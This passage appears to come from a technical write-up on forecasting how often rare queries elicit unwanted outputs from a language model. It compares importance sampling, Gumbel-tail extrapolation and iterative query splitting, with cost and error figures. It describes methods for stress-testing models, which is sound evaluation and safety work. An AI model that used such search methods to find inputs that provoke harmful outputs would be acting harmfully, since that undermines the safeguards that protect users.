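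Searching over queries requires a distribution that a program can sample from and vary. Wu and Hilton's random tokens allow this, but a log of user messages doesn't, because nobody knows how often users would send an edited message, so the tester can't weight it reliably. An extreme value fit needs only the scores of a random sample of messages, which is its main advantage for forecasting ordinary use.

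The methods can also be combined. Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probability of each evaluation query, and the Gumbel-tail method can extend those estimates to more queries. At 500 answers per query, 1,000 queries take 500,000 answers, compared with ten million at 10,000 answers per query. Angell and colleagues suggest this combination but did not fit a tail. Parulekar and Liu also suggest using their estimates this way, but they measure how often random inputs produce a token, so they would first have to adapt the method to fixed queries.

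Errors in the individual estimates tend to raise the forecast, because a query whose risk is overestimated is more likely to appear among the ten highest. In the worked example, random errors of about a factor of two would raise the forecast by only about 0.1σ, where σ is the rise in the elicitation score when queries become 2.7 times as rare. Errors of a factor of ten would raise it by about 1σ. Drawing fresh answers for, say, the top 50 queries and ranking them again would remove much of this bias.

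If a program generates the queries, splitting can also test the fitted line. Six steps, each keeping 100 of 1,000 queries, reach the one-in-a-million level with 5,500 queries in total, plus any extra moves needed to make the copies sufficiently different. Under ideal conditions the error at that level would be about 0.2σ, compared with a standard error of almost 3σ for a line through the ten highest of 1,000 scores. A large disagreement between the two estimates would suggest that the line is wrong, but agreement would support it only for the generated queries.
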